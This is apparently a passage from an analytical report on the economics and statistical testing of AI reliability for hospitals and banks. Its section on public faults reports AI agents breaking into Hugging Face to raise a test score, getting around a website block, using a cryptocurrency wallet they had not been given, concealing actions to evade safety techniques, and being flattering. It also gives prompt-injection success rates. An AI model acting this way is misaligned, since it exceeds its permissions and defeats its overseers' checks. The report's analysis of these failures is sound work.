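Evidence about corporate buyers is weaker. Amodei told Fortune that "businesses value trust and reliability", but he was describing his own company's selling point. VentureBeat argues that Anthropic overtook OpenAI among corporate customers because its models were more predictable. It cites a December 2025 report by Menlo Ventures, which put Anthropic's share of corporate spending on language models at 40% and OpenAI's at 27%. Two years earlier, OpenAI had led by 50% to 12%.

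Menlo Ventures is a large investor in Anthropic. Market shares don't show why customers switched, and VentureBeat's examples don't settle the question. An engineering director at Palo Alto Networks, a security company, praised Anthropic's attention to security, and the software company GitLab said Claude was good at avoiding unsafe or deceptive behaviour. But most of the measured results are about speed. Palo Alto Networks developed features 20% to 30% faster. The drug company Novo Nordisk said it could produce clinical study reports in ten minutes instead of more than ten weeks. VentureBeat calls this a 90% reduction, although it would be more than 99.9%.

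Developers expect demand from medicine and finance, and have launched products for both. Anthropic launched Claude for Financial Services in July 2025, and in January 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI launched products for healthcare organisations. Google released MedGemma, a family of open models for medical text and images, in 2025. A hospital would need test results to establish whether these products make fewer errors than the general models, because the launches are not evidence that they do.

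### Quality that a buyer cannot see

*The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), by the economist George Akerlof, explains how a market can fail when sellers know more than buyers. The owner of a used car knows whether it is a lemon (a bad car), but the buyer does not, so the buyer offers only what an average car is worth. Owners of good cars then refuse to sell, which lowers the average quality of the cars on sale. Buyers respond by offering even less, and more good cars are withdrawn.

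Buyers of AI models have a similar problem. In the earlier example, suppose that half of the suppliers sell models with a 1% error rate, half sell models with a 5% error rate, and the buyer cannot tell them apart. The average error rate is 3%, so the buyer keeps the $4 check and gets $6 of value from either kind of model. The buyer therefore has no reason to pay more for the better model, although it would be worth $8 to a buyer who knew its error rate. If reaching 1% costs a developer an extra $1 a task, the improvement is worth making, but the developer cannot recover the money.

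Unlike Akerlof's buyer, a hospital can try the model on hundreds of its own past cases before paying for it. This will reveal common errors, but the hospital depends more on what the developer publishes to learn about rare ones.

Published results show differences between developers. VentureBeat reports that on one Gray Swan benchmark for prompt injection, attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5, 12.5% against Gemini 3 Pro and 21.9% against GPT-5.1. Those models are about a year old, so the order may have changed. The leading developers' results also differed in the Princeton tests of reworded instructions. A buyer who looks only at an overall score may miss such differences.

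Developers also choose which measures to publish. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.5 included attacks with up to 200 attempts, while OpenAI's card for GPT-5 gave results for a single attempt. OpenAI has since published a test of GPT-6 Astra with 15 attempts, which makes comparison somewhat easier. VentureBeat thinks Anthropic's 153-page card is more useful to purchasing departments than OpenAI's 60-page card. A long card can be useful, but its length is easier to observe than the quality of its tests.

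### Guarantees, insurance and who pays for errors

In other markets, sellers prove quality by offering a guarantee. A company that promises to repair any car that breaks down within a year will lose money if its cars are bad. The guarantees that AI developers commonly offer cover things other than the quality of their models.

Developers may promise a certain uptime, the share of time that a service is working. A promise of 99.9% uptime allows nearly nine hours of downtime a year, and a developer could keep it even if every answer were wrong. Developers may also offer an indemnity, a promise to cover a customer's legal costs. In late 2023, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that they would defend business customers against certain copyright claims. That protects a bank if someone claims the model copied their writing, but not if the model approves a fraudulent payment.

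Software contracts commonly limit what the supplier must pay when its product causes a loss, which weakens the developer's reason to prevent errors. Suppose a developer could cut the error rate from 1% to 0.5% at a cost of $0.50 per task, and that with no human check this would prevent $1 of harm per task. A developer that had to pay for the harm would make the change. If the customer pays for the harm instead, the developer will make the change only if customers can see the improvement and will pay more for it.

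Insurance could help, because an insurer that charged less for well-tested models would show buyers which models it trusted. It would work best for frequent, modest losses, which insurers can estimate from past claims, and may not work at all for the largest losses. According to Nolan's article on the prospectus, Anthropic warns that no single insurer, and possibly not even the whole industry, could cover a catastrophic AI incident.

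Anthropic also told investors that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing what they are doing. As a result, the company's ability to measure how well the models follow its intentions "may decline". An AI developer may therefore not know how unreliable its own model is, unlike Akerlof's seller, who knows that the car is bad.

### Models that the customer can freeze

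A buyer can learn more about a model that stays the same. Suppose a thorough test costs a bank $50,000 and the bank runs 100,000 tasks a year. Testing once a year costs $0.50 a task. If the developer replaces the model every three months and the bank repeats the test each time, testing costs $2 a task. At a 1% error rate, that cancels the bank's entire gain from dropping the human check.

Frequent releases therefore create problems for careful customers. VentureBeat notes that OpenAI released GPT-5.2 only a month after GPT-5.1, and argues that changes in the models' style disrupted companies with established ways of working.

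Open-weight models avoid this problem. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so a customer can keep its own copy. Many of the best come from Chinese companies such as DeepSeek. In VentureBeat's view, DeepSeek and Meta's Llama models were competing on cost and control but not yet on reliability. PitchBook thinks open-weight models are closing the gap in capability but lack the support that large companies expect.

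Freezing a model takes work from the customer and makes the model more predictable, but not more accurate. The developer may also earn little from a reliable open-weight model, because other companies can run the same file and charge for it. This gives the developer less reason to pay for improvements that only a hospital or bank would notice. However, outsiders can test an open-weight model as much as they like without the developer changing it partway through.

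### Faults that become public

If competition improves reliability, developers should correct faults that might drive customers away. Two examples come from OpenAI. In April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users, then reversed the change within days, after users complained. When two security companies tested GPT-5, their attacks succeeded 89% of the time at first and less than 1% of the time after two weeks of patches, according to VentureBeat. New attacks might have succeeded more often, but OpenAI clearly could act quickly.

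Users or outside testers had noticed both these faults. OpenAI's reports on its own agents show that less visible faults can take months to come to light. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI then set up a public page for cases of its models acting without permission. By mid-October, the page listed 19 cases, as Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. Most had happened in May or June, but OpenAI had discovered or disclosed them only months later.

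Two of the cases involved the kinds of data and money that hospitals and banks look after:

- An internal model downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds from a government website. The site had blocked its first request, and the model found a way around the controls. A second model, which graded the work, marked some of the resulting answers as correct.
- A model from the GPT-5.6 Sol family found a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it, and used it to pay for something it needed for a task. This happened on June 26, and OpenAI discovered it in September.

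In both cases, the model's written reasoning included doubts about whether the action was ethical or permitted, but the model went ahead anyway. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, thinks that training may have encouraged the behaviour behind the Hugging Face break-in. If an automated grader fails to detect that a model has cheated, it rewards the cheating and makes the model more likely to cheat again. A developer that relies on automated grading to train models faster can therefore make them less reliable without realising it.

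These reports do not show how often OpenAI's products fail, because many of the cases involved internal models or tests, and nobody outside the company knows how many tasks its agents completed without trouble. The reports also do not show that OpenAI is less careful than its rivals. A company that publishes its failures can look worse than one that does not, which gives every company a reason not to publish them.

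Customer demand was not the only reason OpenAI began publishing these cases. An incident in which its agents filled a German wiki became public before the company disclosed it. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's leaders had known about it for weeks. The European code of practice that OpenAI has signed sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but the wiki incident did not clearly fit either category. OpenAI said in a statement, published in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, that neither it nor the wider field had a clear standard for reporting such behaviour.

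*In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) says that OpenAI published the first six reports under its new rules in September. OpenAI says it has since cut off live internet access during training and testing, improved its grading, and extended its monitoring to all of that work. These changes are useful if they work as described. Bad publicity probably did more to prompt them than competition for customers, although a company that sells to businesses has reason to worry about both.

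### Speed against care

Competition can also push developers to release a model before they finish testing it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares their position to the prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side does better by acting selfishly but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. In the invented example below, two developers, A and B, can each release a model now or test it for two more months. Each pair of numbers gives A's profit and then B's, in millions of dollars.

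| | B tests for longer | B releases now |
|---|---|---|
| A tests for longer | 10, 10 | 4, 12 |
| A releases now | 12, 4 | 6, 6 |

Whatever B does, A earns $2 million more by releasing now, and the same is true for B. Both therefore release early and earn $6 million each, although they would have earned $10 million each if both had waited. But if customers noticed the faults in an early release and took away $3 million of business, both companies would do better to wait. Whether competition rewards speed or care therefore depends partly on how well customers can notice faults.

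Anthropic made a similar argument in June 2026 when it explained why it would not stop unilaterally, warning that "whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead" (Quartz, 2026). By September, Fortune (2026) described Anthropic and OpenAI as competing to look attentive to safety without slowing down so much that they lost customers to a more capable model. OpenAI had paused some of its training after the Hugging Face break-in.

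Anthropic went further than its June argument suggested when Amodei announced on November 30 that it had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The delay was meant to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how well it follows people's intentions and values. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic would also hold back general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse were better. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes the announcement as the second part of a September essay in which Amodei had called for slower AI development.

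The decision required sacrifices in staff and time. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. Amodei called six weeks a "very substantial" delay in a race this close. He nonetheless proposed that companies wait longer, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more powerful model to help develop the next one, and Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait.

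Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. This suggests investors did not expect the delay to do much damage, and perhaps thought customers would approve. But this was only one morning's trading, the company had been listed for less than two weeks, and rumours that it had found new ways to break encryption had spread over the weekend.

Anthropic had reasons to act besides pleasing customers. Earlier in November, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a research and campaign group, had declared that Anthropic was not a safe developer. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the public good, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The delay shows that a leading developer will sometimes give up speed, but competition may not have been the reason.

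Reliability in the everyday sense is not its main purpose either. Better alignment might lead to fewer unauthorised refunds or downloads, but protecting the weights will not make a model's answers more consistent or help it detect its own errors. Hospitals and banks may benefit more simply from the pause in releases, because they will have more time to use the models they have already tested, as long as Anthropic keeps its current models available.

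## How much reliability is enough, and how testing can show it

Before a hospital or bank tests an AI product, it has to decide how rare harmful errors must be. Engineers in aviation and the process industries have set such limits for decades, requiring failures that could cause more harm to be rarer.

### Targets based on harm

The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, sets these limits for failures of aircraft systems:

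| Severity | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Physical distress, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in 1 billion |

The limit of one in a billion applies to each possible catastrophic failure, not to the aircraft as a whole. British regulators derived it from their work on the supersonic airliner Concorde. They put severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that a tenth of these came from the aircraft's systems. They then assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 possible catastrophic system failures, and divided the risk equally among them:

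(1 / 1,000,000) × (1/10) × (1/100) = 1 in 1 billion

At this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of one such failure in 30 years (Littlewood and Strigini, *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, 1993).

Besides meeting this number, a manufacturer must show the FAA that no single failure can cause a catastrophe. The FAA accepts in its guidance that exhaustive testing of complex systems may be impossible, so manufacturers can use strict development procedures to reduce design errors.

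IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, has four safety integrity levels (SILs). Each level has one limit for systems that rarely have to act, such as an emergency shutdown, and another for systems that act often or continuously. The software company itemis lists the limits as follows:

| Level | Low demand: chance of failing when needed | High or continuous demand: chance of a dangerous failure per hour |
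|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 1 billion |

The equipment maker PR electronics gives the same figures. Britain's Health and Safety Executive also gives a limit of one in a billion per hour, but its lowest figure for low demand is one in a million. It wrote its guidance while parts of the standard were still drafts, which may explain the difference.

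The automation company Omron explains how to set the target for low demand in *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?* If a dangerous situation arises d times a year and the owner can tolerate h accidents a year, the safety system may fail in at most a fraction h/d of those situations. Suppose a tank overheats once in ten years and its owner can tolerate one explosion in 20,000 years. The shutdown system may then fail at most once in 2,000 demands, which requires SIL 3.

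An assistant that reads referral letters all day is closer to continuous use. If it reads ten letters an hour, even the loosest SIL 1 limit would allow only one dangerous error in a million letters. But the comparison is rough. According to itemis, the numerical limits apply to random hardware failures, such as a part wearing out. A language model's errors are more like design faults, since every copy of the model has the same weaknesses.

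For software, the standard instead recommends stricter working methods at each level. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, found it "astonishing" that users of the standard still could not agree how reliable those methods make a system. So a supplier that followed the methods for SIL 2 would still have to measure its product's error rate.

### From a target to a number of tests

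Suppose a hospital decides that its assistant may make a harmful error in fewer than 1 in 10,000 cases. If p is the true error rate and the hospital tests n independent cases, the chance of seeing no errors is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound, p_u, is the error rate at which this chance is only 5%:

(1 − p_u)^n = 0.05

p_u = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) gives the exact formula for small drug trials. The approximation uses 3 because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

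| Error rate to rule out | Cases needed with no errors |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
| 1 in 1 million | 2,995,731 |

The hospital therefore needs about 30,000 cases without a harmful error. Even then, an assistant with an error rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 would have a 5% chance of passing.

Drug safety specialists already use this "rule of three". According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulators require it for estimating the risk of a side effect that no trial participant had. It also applies to subgroups. If 600 of the hospital's 30,000 cases were children, finding no errors among them would show only that the error rate for children was below 1 in 200.

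If the hospital sees one error, the upper bound is the value of p_u that solves

(1 − p_u)^n + n p_u (1 − p_u)^(n − 1) = 0.05

which is about 4.74/n. One error in 30,000 cases therefore raises the bound to about 1.6 in 10,000, and the assistant fails the test. To allow for one error, the hospital needs about 47,400 cases, and to allow for two it needs about 63,000.

It has to choose the size of the test in advance. Suppose it plans 30,000 cases and extends the test to 47,400 only if it sees one error. An assistant with an error rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 then has two chances to pass, which raises its overall probability of passing from 5% to about 7.6%.

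A good assistant can also fail the test. One that averages one harmful error in 30,000 cases has a third of the error rate the hospital allows, but it has only a 37% chance of completing 30,000 cases without an error. To have a 90% chance, it would need an error rate of about 1 in 284,000. A supplier that is confident in its product might therefore prefer a larger test that allows a few errors.

### When the formula gives false confidence

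The formula assumes that the cases are independent. A hospital might reach 30,000 by taking 300 real letters and having software write 100 versions of each. If all versions of a letter pass or fail together, the hospital has really tested only 300 cases, and the upper bound is 1 in 100. For a less extreme correlation, a rough guide to the equivalent number of independent cases is

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

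where m is the number of versions of each letter and ρ is the correlation between their results. Even a correlation of 0.1 reduces the 30,000 cases to about 2,750, which raises the bound to about 1 in 900.

The test cases must also resemble those the assistant will handle in use. Suppose 1% of real letters are handwritten, the assistant makes a harmful error on 5% of those, and the test contains none. The handwritten letters alone would produce 5 harmful errors per 10,000 letters, five times the limit, no matter how many typed letters the assistant had handled correctly in the test. Littlewood and Strigini note that engineers had no way to convert a test result from one environment into a prediction for another.

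Testing also depends on graders recognising the errors. If they notice only half of them, the hospital needs 60,000 apparently clean cases instead of 30,000. More cases won't reveal a kind of error that the graders always miss. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* similarly advises readers of drug trials that report no harm to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for it, as well as how many patients they studied.

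Good grading takes a lot of time. A doctor who spent five minutes on each of 30,000 answers would need 2,500 hours, more than a year of full-time work. A language model could grade them faster, but it might miss errors for the same reasons the assistant made them, and a person would still have to check the answers it marked wrong, because some would be right.

The hospital can no longer rely on its earlier count of clean cases when the developer replaces the model or the hospital itself corrects a fault. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse this could make the system. If the hospital finds an error in case 20,000 and rewrites the assistant's instructions, it cannot simply continue counting from case 20,001.

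Finally, the formula offers no protection against an attacker, who deliberately looks for the rare inputs that cause errors.

### The limits of testing very reliable software

Two papers from 1993 showed that testing could not establish the reliability that aviation requires of its software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. On average, such a system would run for about 10 billion hours before failing. Testers would have to run one copy for about 1.14 million years to see a failure, or 10,000 copies at once for 114 years.

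Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion from Bayesian statistics, which combine a person's earlier beliefs with new evidence. If someone with no earlier beliefs about a program watches it run for t_0 hours without a failure, the probability that it will run for another t hours without one is

R(t) = t_0 / (t_0 + t)

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has a 50% chance of running for another 1,000 without one. Testers would have to see a billion hours without a failure before the program had a 50% chance of lasting a billion more.

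Finding and fixing faults also becomes less productive over time, because the most frequent faults tend to appear first. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, the estimated average time between failures was 289 units after 6,380 units of testing and 1,054 units after 74,364, so nearly 12 times as much testing made the program 3.6 times as reliable.

A supplier's past success is limited evidence too. If all of its previous n products met the target and nothing else is known, the estimated chance that the next one will meet it is

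(n + 1) / (n + 2)

Eight successes out of eight would give 90%, which would be weak support for a claim that a new product fails less than once in a million cases.

Another idea is to run several programs and take a majority vote. If three programs each fail once in a million inputs and their failures are independent, at least two will fail on the same input only about three times in a trillion. Butler and Finelli doubted that failures would be independent, citing an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence would predict.

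One reason is that some inputs are difficult for every program. Suppose two language models each fail on 10% of the hardest 1% of cases, and on no others. Each has an overall error rate of 1 in 1,000, so if their failures were independent, both would fail on the same case once in a million cases. But even if their failures were unrelated within the hard cases, both would fail once in 10,000 cases, 100 times as often. Using a second model can still help, but the hospital has to test the pair together to find out how much.

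Despite these arguments, statistical testing can be practical in some cases. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system made one decision a day and could be tested ten times a second, testers would need about 1.3 years to show that it met the aviation target. They added that checking the answers often takes much longer than running the program. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. He adds that where they can measure it, merely following a standard may cause them to miss chances to reduce risk.

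In their 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini denied that they had set a fixed limit on what testing could show. Faster computers had made long simulated tests feasible, so trust in the testing software and the grading had become more important. Requirements had also become stricter. The protection system for a proposed British nuclear reactor was allowed to fail no more than once in a billion demands, compared with once in 10 million for the Sizewell B reactor 20 years earlier.

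The limits of testing matter less for current language models, because many of them make errors far more often than once in a million cases. If a model has a harmful error rate of 1%, a test of 300 cases has about a 95% chance of finding at least one such error. A hospital can therefore reject many unsuitable products with a small test, even if it cannot run one large enough to prove that a very good product is reliable enough.

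In *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, Bishop questions whether the software itself has to meet such strict targets. Other safeguards can prevent an error from causing harm. For example, a simple program could block any insulin dose above a fixed maximum, and engineers could test that program much more thoroughly than the language model that suggested the dose.

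### What a human reviewer adds

The usual safeguard in medicine and finance is a person who checks the model's work. Suppose a model handles one million patient encounters and makes a harmful error in 0.1% of them, and a reviewer catches 80% of the errors. If N is the number of encounters, p the error rate and c the share of errors that the reviewer catches, the number left is

N × p × (1 − c) = 1,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.2 = 200

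This is 2 errors in 10,000 encounters, so the model and reviewer together would still miss the hospital's target of 1 in 10,000. If the reviewer became less attentive and caught only 50% of errors, 500 would remain.

Staying attentive is difficult when errors are rare. A reviewer who reads 100 records a day would see one harmful error every ten working days on average. Reviewers can also change correct answers to wrong ones. If they did this to 1 in 10,000 correct answers, they would add about 100 errors.

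HSE usually assumes that an industrial operator who must respond to a safety alarm will fail to take the right action 1 time in 10. With exceptional care in design and training, this may fall to 1 in 100. A reviewer would miss 100 of the 1,000 errors at the first rate and 10 at the second. But reviewers may well do worse than operators, because they often have to notice an error in fluent text with no alarm to warn them.

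Some errors are also harder to see than others. A dose 100 times too high is obvious to a doctor, while a missing allergy may be visible only to someone who reads the whole record. Suppose 700 of the 1,000 errors are obvious and the reviewer catches 95% of them, while the other 300 are subtle and the reviewer catches 45%. That is 80% overall. If the developer then improves the model so that it makes only 100 obvious errors but still makes 300 subtle ones, the results could be:

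| | Errors made | Errors caught | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1,000 | 800 | 200 |
| Improved model, equally attentive reviewer | 400 | 230 | 170 |
| Improved model, less attentive reviewer | 400 | 155 | 245 |

In the last row, the reviewer has come to trust the model and catches only 80% of the obvious errors and 25% of the subtle ones. The improved model makes 60% fewer errors, but more errors reach patients. The figures are invented, but they show why a hospital should test the model and reviewer together instead of multiplying the model's error rate by a catch rate measured with an older model.

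One way to measure a catch rate is to plant known errors among the records. If a reviewer catches 80 of 100 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is roughly 71% to 87%. The planted errors should be as subtle as the real ones. Even then, reviewers may pay more attention than usual if they see errors more often or know about the test.

### A fixed limit or a comparison with people

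The hospital's limit of 1 in 10,000 is an absolute target, because it stays the same regardless of how well people do the work. The hospital could instead compare the assistant with its present staff. Littlewood and Strigini suggested that this might be sensible for robotic surgery. Human surgeons make many errors, so a robot of only moderate reliability could still reduce the risk to patients.

No test can show that two error rates are exactly equal. Researchers therefore choose a non-inferiority margin, the largest increase in errors that they would accept, before the test begins. If p_new and p_old are the error rates of the assistant and the staff, and Δ is the margin, the assistant passes when

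the 95% upper bound on (p_new − p_old) < Δ

Suppose staff make harmful errors in 2.0% of 10,000 cases, the assistant makes them in 2.1% of another 10,000, and the test allows a margin of 0.5 percentage points. The upper bound on the difference is about 0.43 points, so the assistant passes, even though it made more errors than the staff. Over a million cases, that margin could allow up to 5,000 extra harmful errors. If a hospital repeatedly replaced one system with another that was "no worse", its harmful error rate could also rise by up to 0.5 points each time, unless it kept comparing new systems with the original staff.

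A smaller margin gives patients more protection but needs a much larger test. If the two true error rates are equal at p, the number of cases needed in each group for an 80% chance of passing is about

n = 12.4 × p(1 − p) / Δ²

For a 2% error rate, this gives about 9,700 cases per group with a margin of 0.5 percentage points, and about 240,000 with a margin of 0.1 percentage points.

Some researchers set the margin as a ratio. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, a study of an inhaled painkiller, planned for a ratio limit of 1.05, meaning at most 5% more liver problems than in a comparison group. It assumed that 0.5% of the comparison patients would have such problems. At that rate, its 1,250 methoxyflurane patients would have about six cases, and one extra case would raise the ratio by about 16%, so the margin looks very strict for a study of this size.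 The researchers also used the rule of three, under which finding no cases among 1,250 patients would have shown that the rate was below 2.4 per 1,000.

The main argument for comparing an AI system with the staff who now do the work is that a strict absolute target can keep out one that would save lives. If staff make harmful errors in 2% of cases and an assistant makes them in 1%, rejecting the assistant because it misses a target of 0.01% leaves patients worse off. The comparison also requires the hospital to measure how well its staff do the work, which it may never have done.

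But a comparison can make poor practice the standard. A hospital with careless staff could accept an assistant that a better hospital would reject. Equal averages can also hide new dangers, for example if the assistant does better with adults but worse with children. A tired doctor's mistakes affect that doctor's patients, whereas a fault in a model can affect patients at every hospital that uses it.

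An absolute target avoids some of these problems because it is the same for every hospital and lets patients see what risk they are being asked to accept. But somebody has to choose the number. Even aviation's one-in-a-billion target began with an estimate of how often severe accidents happened. Littlewood and Strigini regard the acceptable level of risk as a social and political decision, which engineers should not disguise by claiming more than their evidence can prove.

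A hospital could compare an assistant with its staff on common errors and set an absolute limit for the most dangerous ones, because comparing rates of rare errors takes enormous tests. If staff missed 1 emergency in 10,000, showing that the assistant missed at most 1.5 in 10,000 would take nearly 500,000 emergencies in each group. Showing that it missed fewer than 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 emergencies, if it missed none of them. Because only emergencies count toward that total, a small hospital would probably need to pool its records with others or keep a doctor responsible for finding urgent cases.

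## Evidence from medical use

How a model's mistake harms a patient depends on the job the model is doing:

| Use | How an error does harm | What the model must do |
|---|---|---|
| Record-keeping | A wrong or missing fact stays in the record and misleads the next doctor | Record everything important, invent nothing, and mark whatever is unclear |
| Advice to clinicians | A doctor accepts a bad suggestion, or does not notice that a needed test is missing | Cover every necessary step and show how sure it is |
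| Advice to patients | Someone with an emergency stays at home | Notice emergencies, ask for missing facts, and refer the patient to a doctor when unsure |
| Autonomous action | A wrong order takes effect before anyone has read it | Carry out each step correctly, and stop and hand over to a person when unsure |

Suppose a model overlooks a patient's penicillin allergy. If the model is writing a visit note, the omission may do no harm until another doctor relies on the note years later. A doctor who asks the model about treatment may remember the allergy and choose another drug. A patient at home who asks about leftover antibiotics may have nobody to correct the answer, and an agent that can issue prescriptions might send an order for penicillin straight to the pharmacy.

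Sha, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A roadmap for medical large language models* that false reassurance and omissions can have much worse consequences than other errors, and that common measures don't reflect this difference. If one model sends ten people with ordinary headaches to hospital and another tells one person with a brain haemorrhage to lie down, an accuracy score counts ten errors against the first model and one against the second.

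### From exam questions to graded conversations

Developers first tested medical knowledge with exam questions, which supply all the relevant facts and ask for one choice. These questions cannot show whether a model would ask for a missing fact or remember a follow-up appointment. Current models also score too close to the maximum on some of these tests for the results to be useful. *InclusionMed* (2026), a comparison of 22 current models, rejected three tests of medical knowledge for this reason.

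In 2025 OpenAI released HealthBench, a set of 5,000 realistic health conversations. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), 262 physicians with experience in 60 countries helped to develop it. They wrote marking criteria for each conversation, worth between −10 and +10 points, and a language model decides which criteria an answer meets. As *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) explains, the score for a conversation is the points earned divided by the most that an answer could earn:

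score = Σ_j w_j z_j / Σ_j max(w_j, 0)

Here w_j is the value of criterion j, and z_j is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. Suppose a woman writes that she has had pressure in her chest for an hour, and the criteria are:

- tells her to call an ambulance (+10)
- explains the reasons clearly (+6)
- asks about other symptoms (+4)
- suggests waiting until morning (−10)

An answer that tells her to call an ambulance and explains why scores 16/20, or 80%. An answer that explains and asks questions but never mentions an ambulance scores 50%, even though she needs one. This second answer would score zero if it also suggested waiting until morning.

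*Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025) objects that HealthBench deducts points only for dangerous statements that its physicians anticipated, although there are almost limitless ways to give bad advice. The score also depends on the grader. In *MeditronFO* (2026), a different grading model gave one of OpenAI's models 6.9 points more than OpenAI had reported, and 11.6 points more on the hardest questions. The new grader agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another, so it was not obviously a bad one. Buyers should therefore compare only scores from the same grader. *MDIA* (2026) adds that OpenAI has a possible conflict of interest, because it both created the benchmark and sells models, and that no benchmark of this kind can replace trials with patients.

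*InclusionMed* dropped the original HealthBench because it no longer separated models well enough. It uses a newer version, HealthBench Professional, which contains 525 tasks from clinicians' conversations with a chatbot. The table shows results for five of the six highest-ranked models. The overall score is the average of the scores on this test and four others, and the remaining columns cover only HealthBench Professional.

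| | Overall score | Psychiatry | Treatment planning | Safety and ethics | Patient communication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.1 | 53.5 | 53.8 | 51.0 | 64.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 48.9 | 64.6 | 58.4 | 58.9 | 69.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 48.9 | 45.4 | 55.5 | 48.4 | 68.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 45.1 | 70.2 | 63.3 | 62.5 | 82.0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.7 | 30.0 | 39.1 | 21.0 | 61.4 |

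Astra and DeepSeek are less than two points apart overall, but Astra scored three times as high on safety and ethics. Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 have the same overall score but differ by 19 points in psychiatry. Some categories may contain few cases, so small differences mean little. Still, a psychiatric clinic that chose by overall score could easily pick the wrong model.

The ten highest-ranked models all did better at communicating with patients than at making clinical decisions. A model that writes clearly and kindly may therefore seem more competent than it is. None of the five tests in *InclusionMed* was designed mainly to assess advice to patients. Of the 338 tasks that the researchers could link to a country, 318 were set in the United States.

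### The worst of several answers

HealthBench also has a measure for answers that vary. Researchers collect several answers to the same question and calculate the worst score that they would expect among k of them. If s_1 to s_n are the scores of n answers, from worst to best, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, then

worst-at-k = Σ_i s_i × C(n − i, k − 1) / C(n, k)

Suppose nine of ten answers score 80% and the tenth scores zero. The average is 72%. Half of all possible groups of five answers include the bad one, so worst-at-5 is 40%, and worst-at-10 is zero. Like pass^k, worst-at-k suits a hospital where many patients will ask the same question.

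*Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* reports that the leading models of 2025 had worst-case scores on HealthBench about a third below their averages. *A Novel Evaluation Benchmark for Medical LLMs* (2025) also measured worst-case scores, using 60 cases of its own and ten answers to each. When only the worst of the ten answers counted (k = 10), the score of MedGPT, a specialised medical model, fell by about a third, while those of Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3-235B fell by two-thirds. Claude 3.7 had the lowest score, below 0.1 out of 1.

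The drops in score are too large for a hospital to ignore, although these models are old and a low worst score does not always mean danger, since an answer can lose points for being brief. *InclusionMed* collected eight answers from each current model to every HealthBench Professional question, but ranks the models by their average score.

### Counting potential harm

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, tried to measure harm directly. They started with 4,356 written consultations at Stanford, in which a primary care doctor had asked a specialist for advice, and turned 100 of them into test cases in ten specialties. They listed 4,249 actions a doctor might consider in these cases, such as ordering a blood test or starting a drug. Three physicians rated each action on a scale from 1 (severely harmful to do) to 9 (severely harmful to leave out). An error counted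 as severe only if all three agreed.

In one case, a woman with advanced skin cancer had a severe reaction to an immunotherapy infusion and wanted to continue treatment. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model, suggested a slower infusion with other drugs to reduce the reaction.

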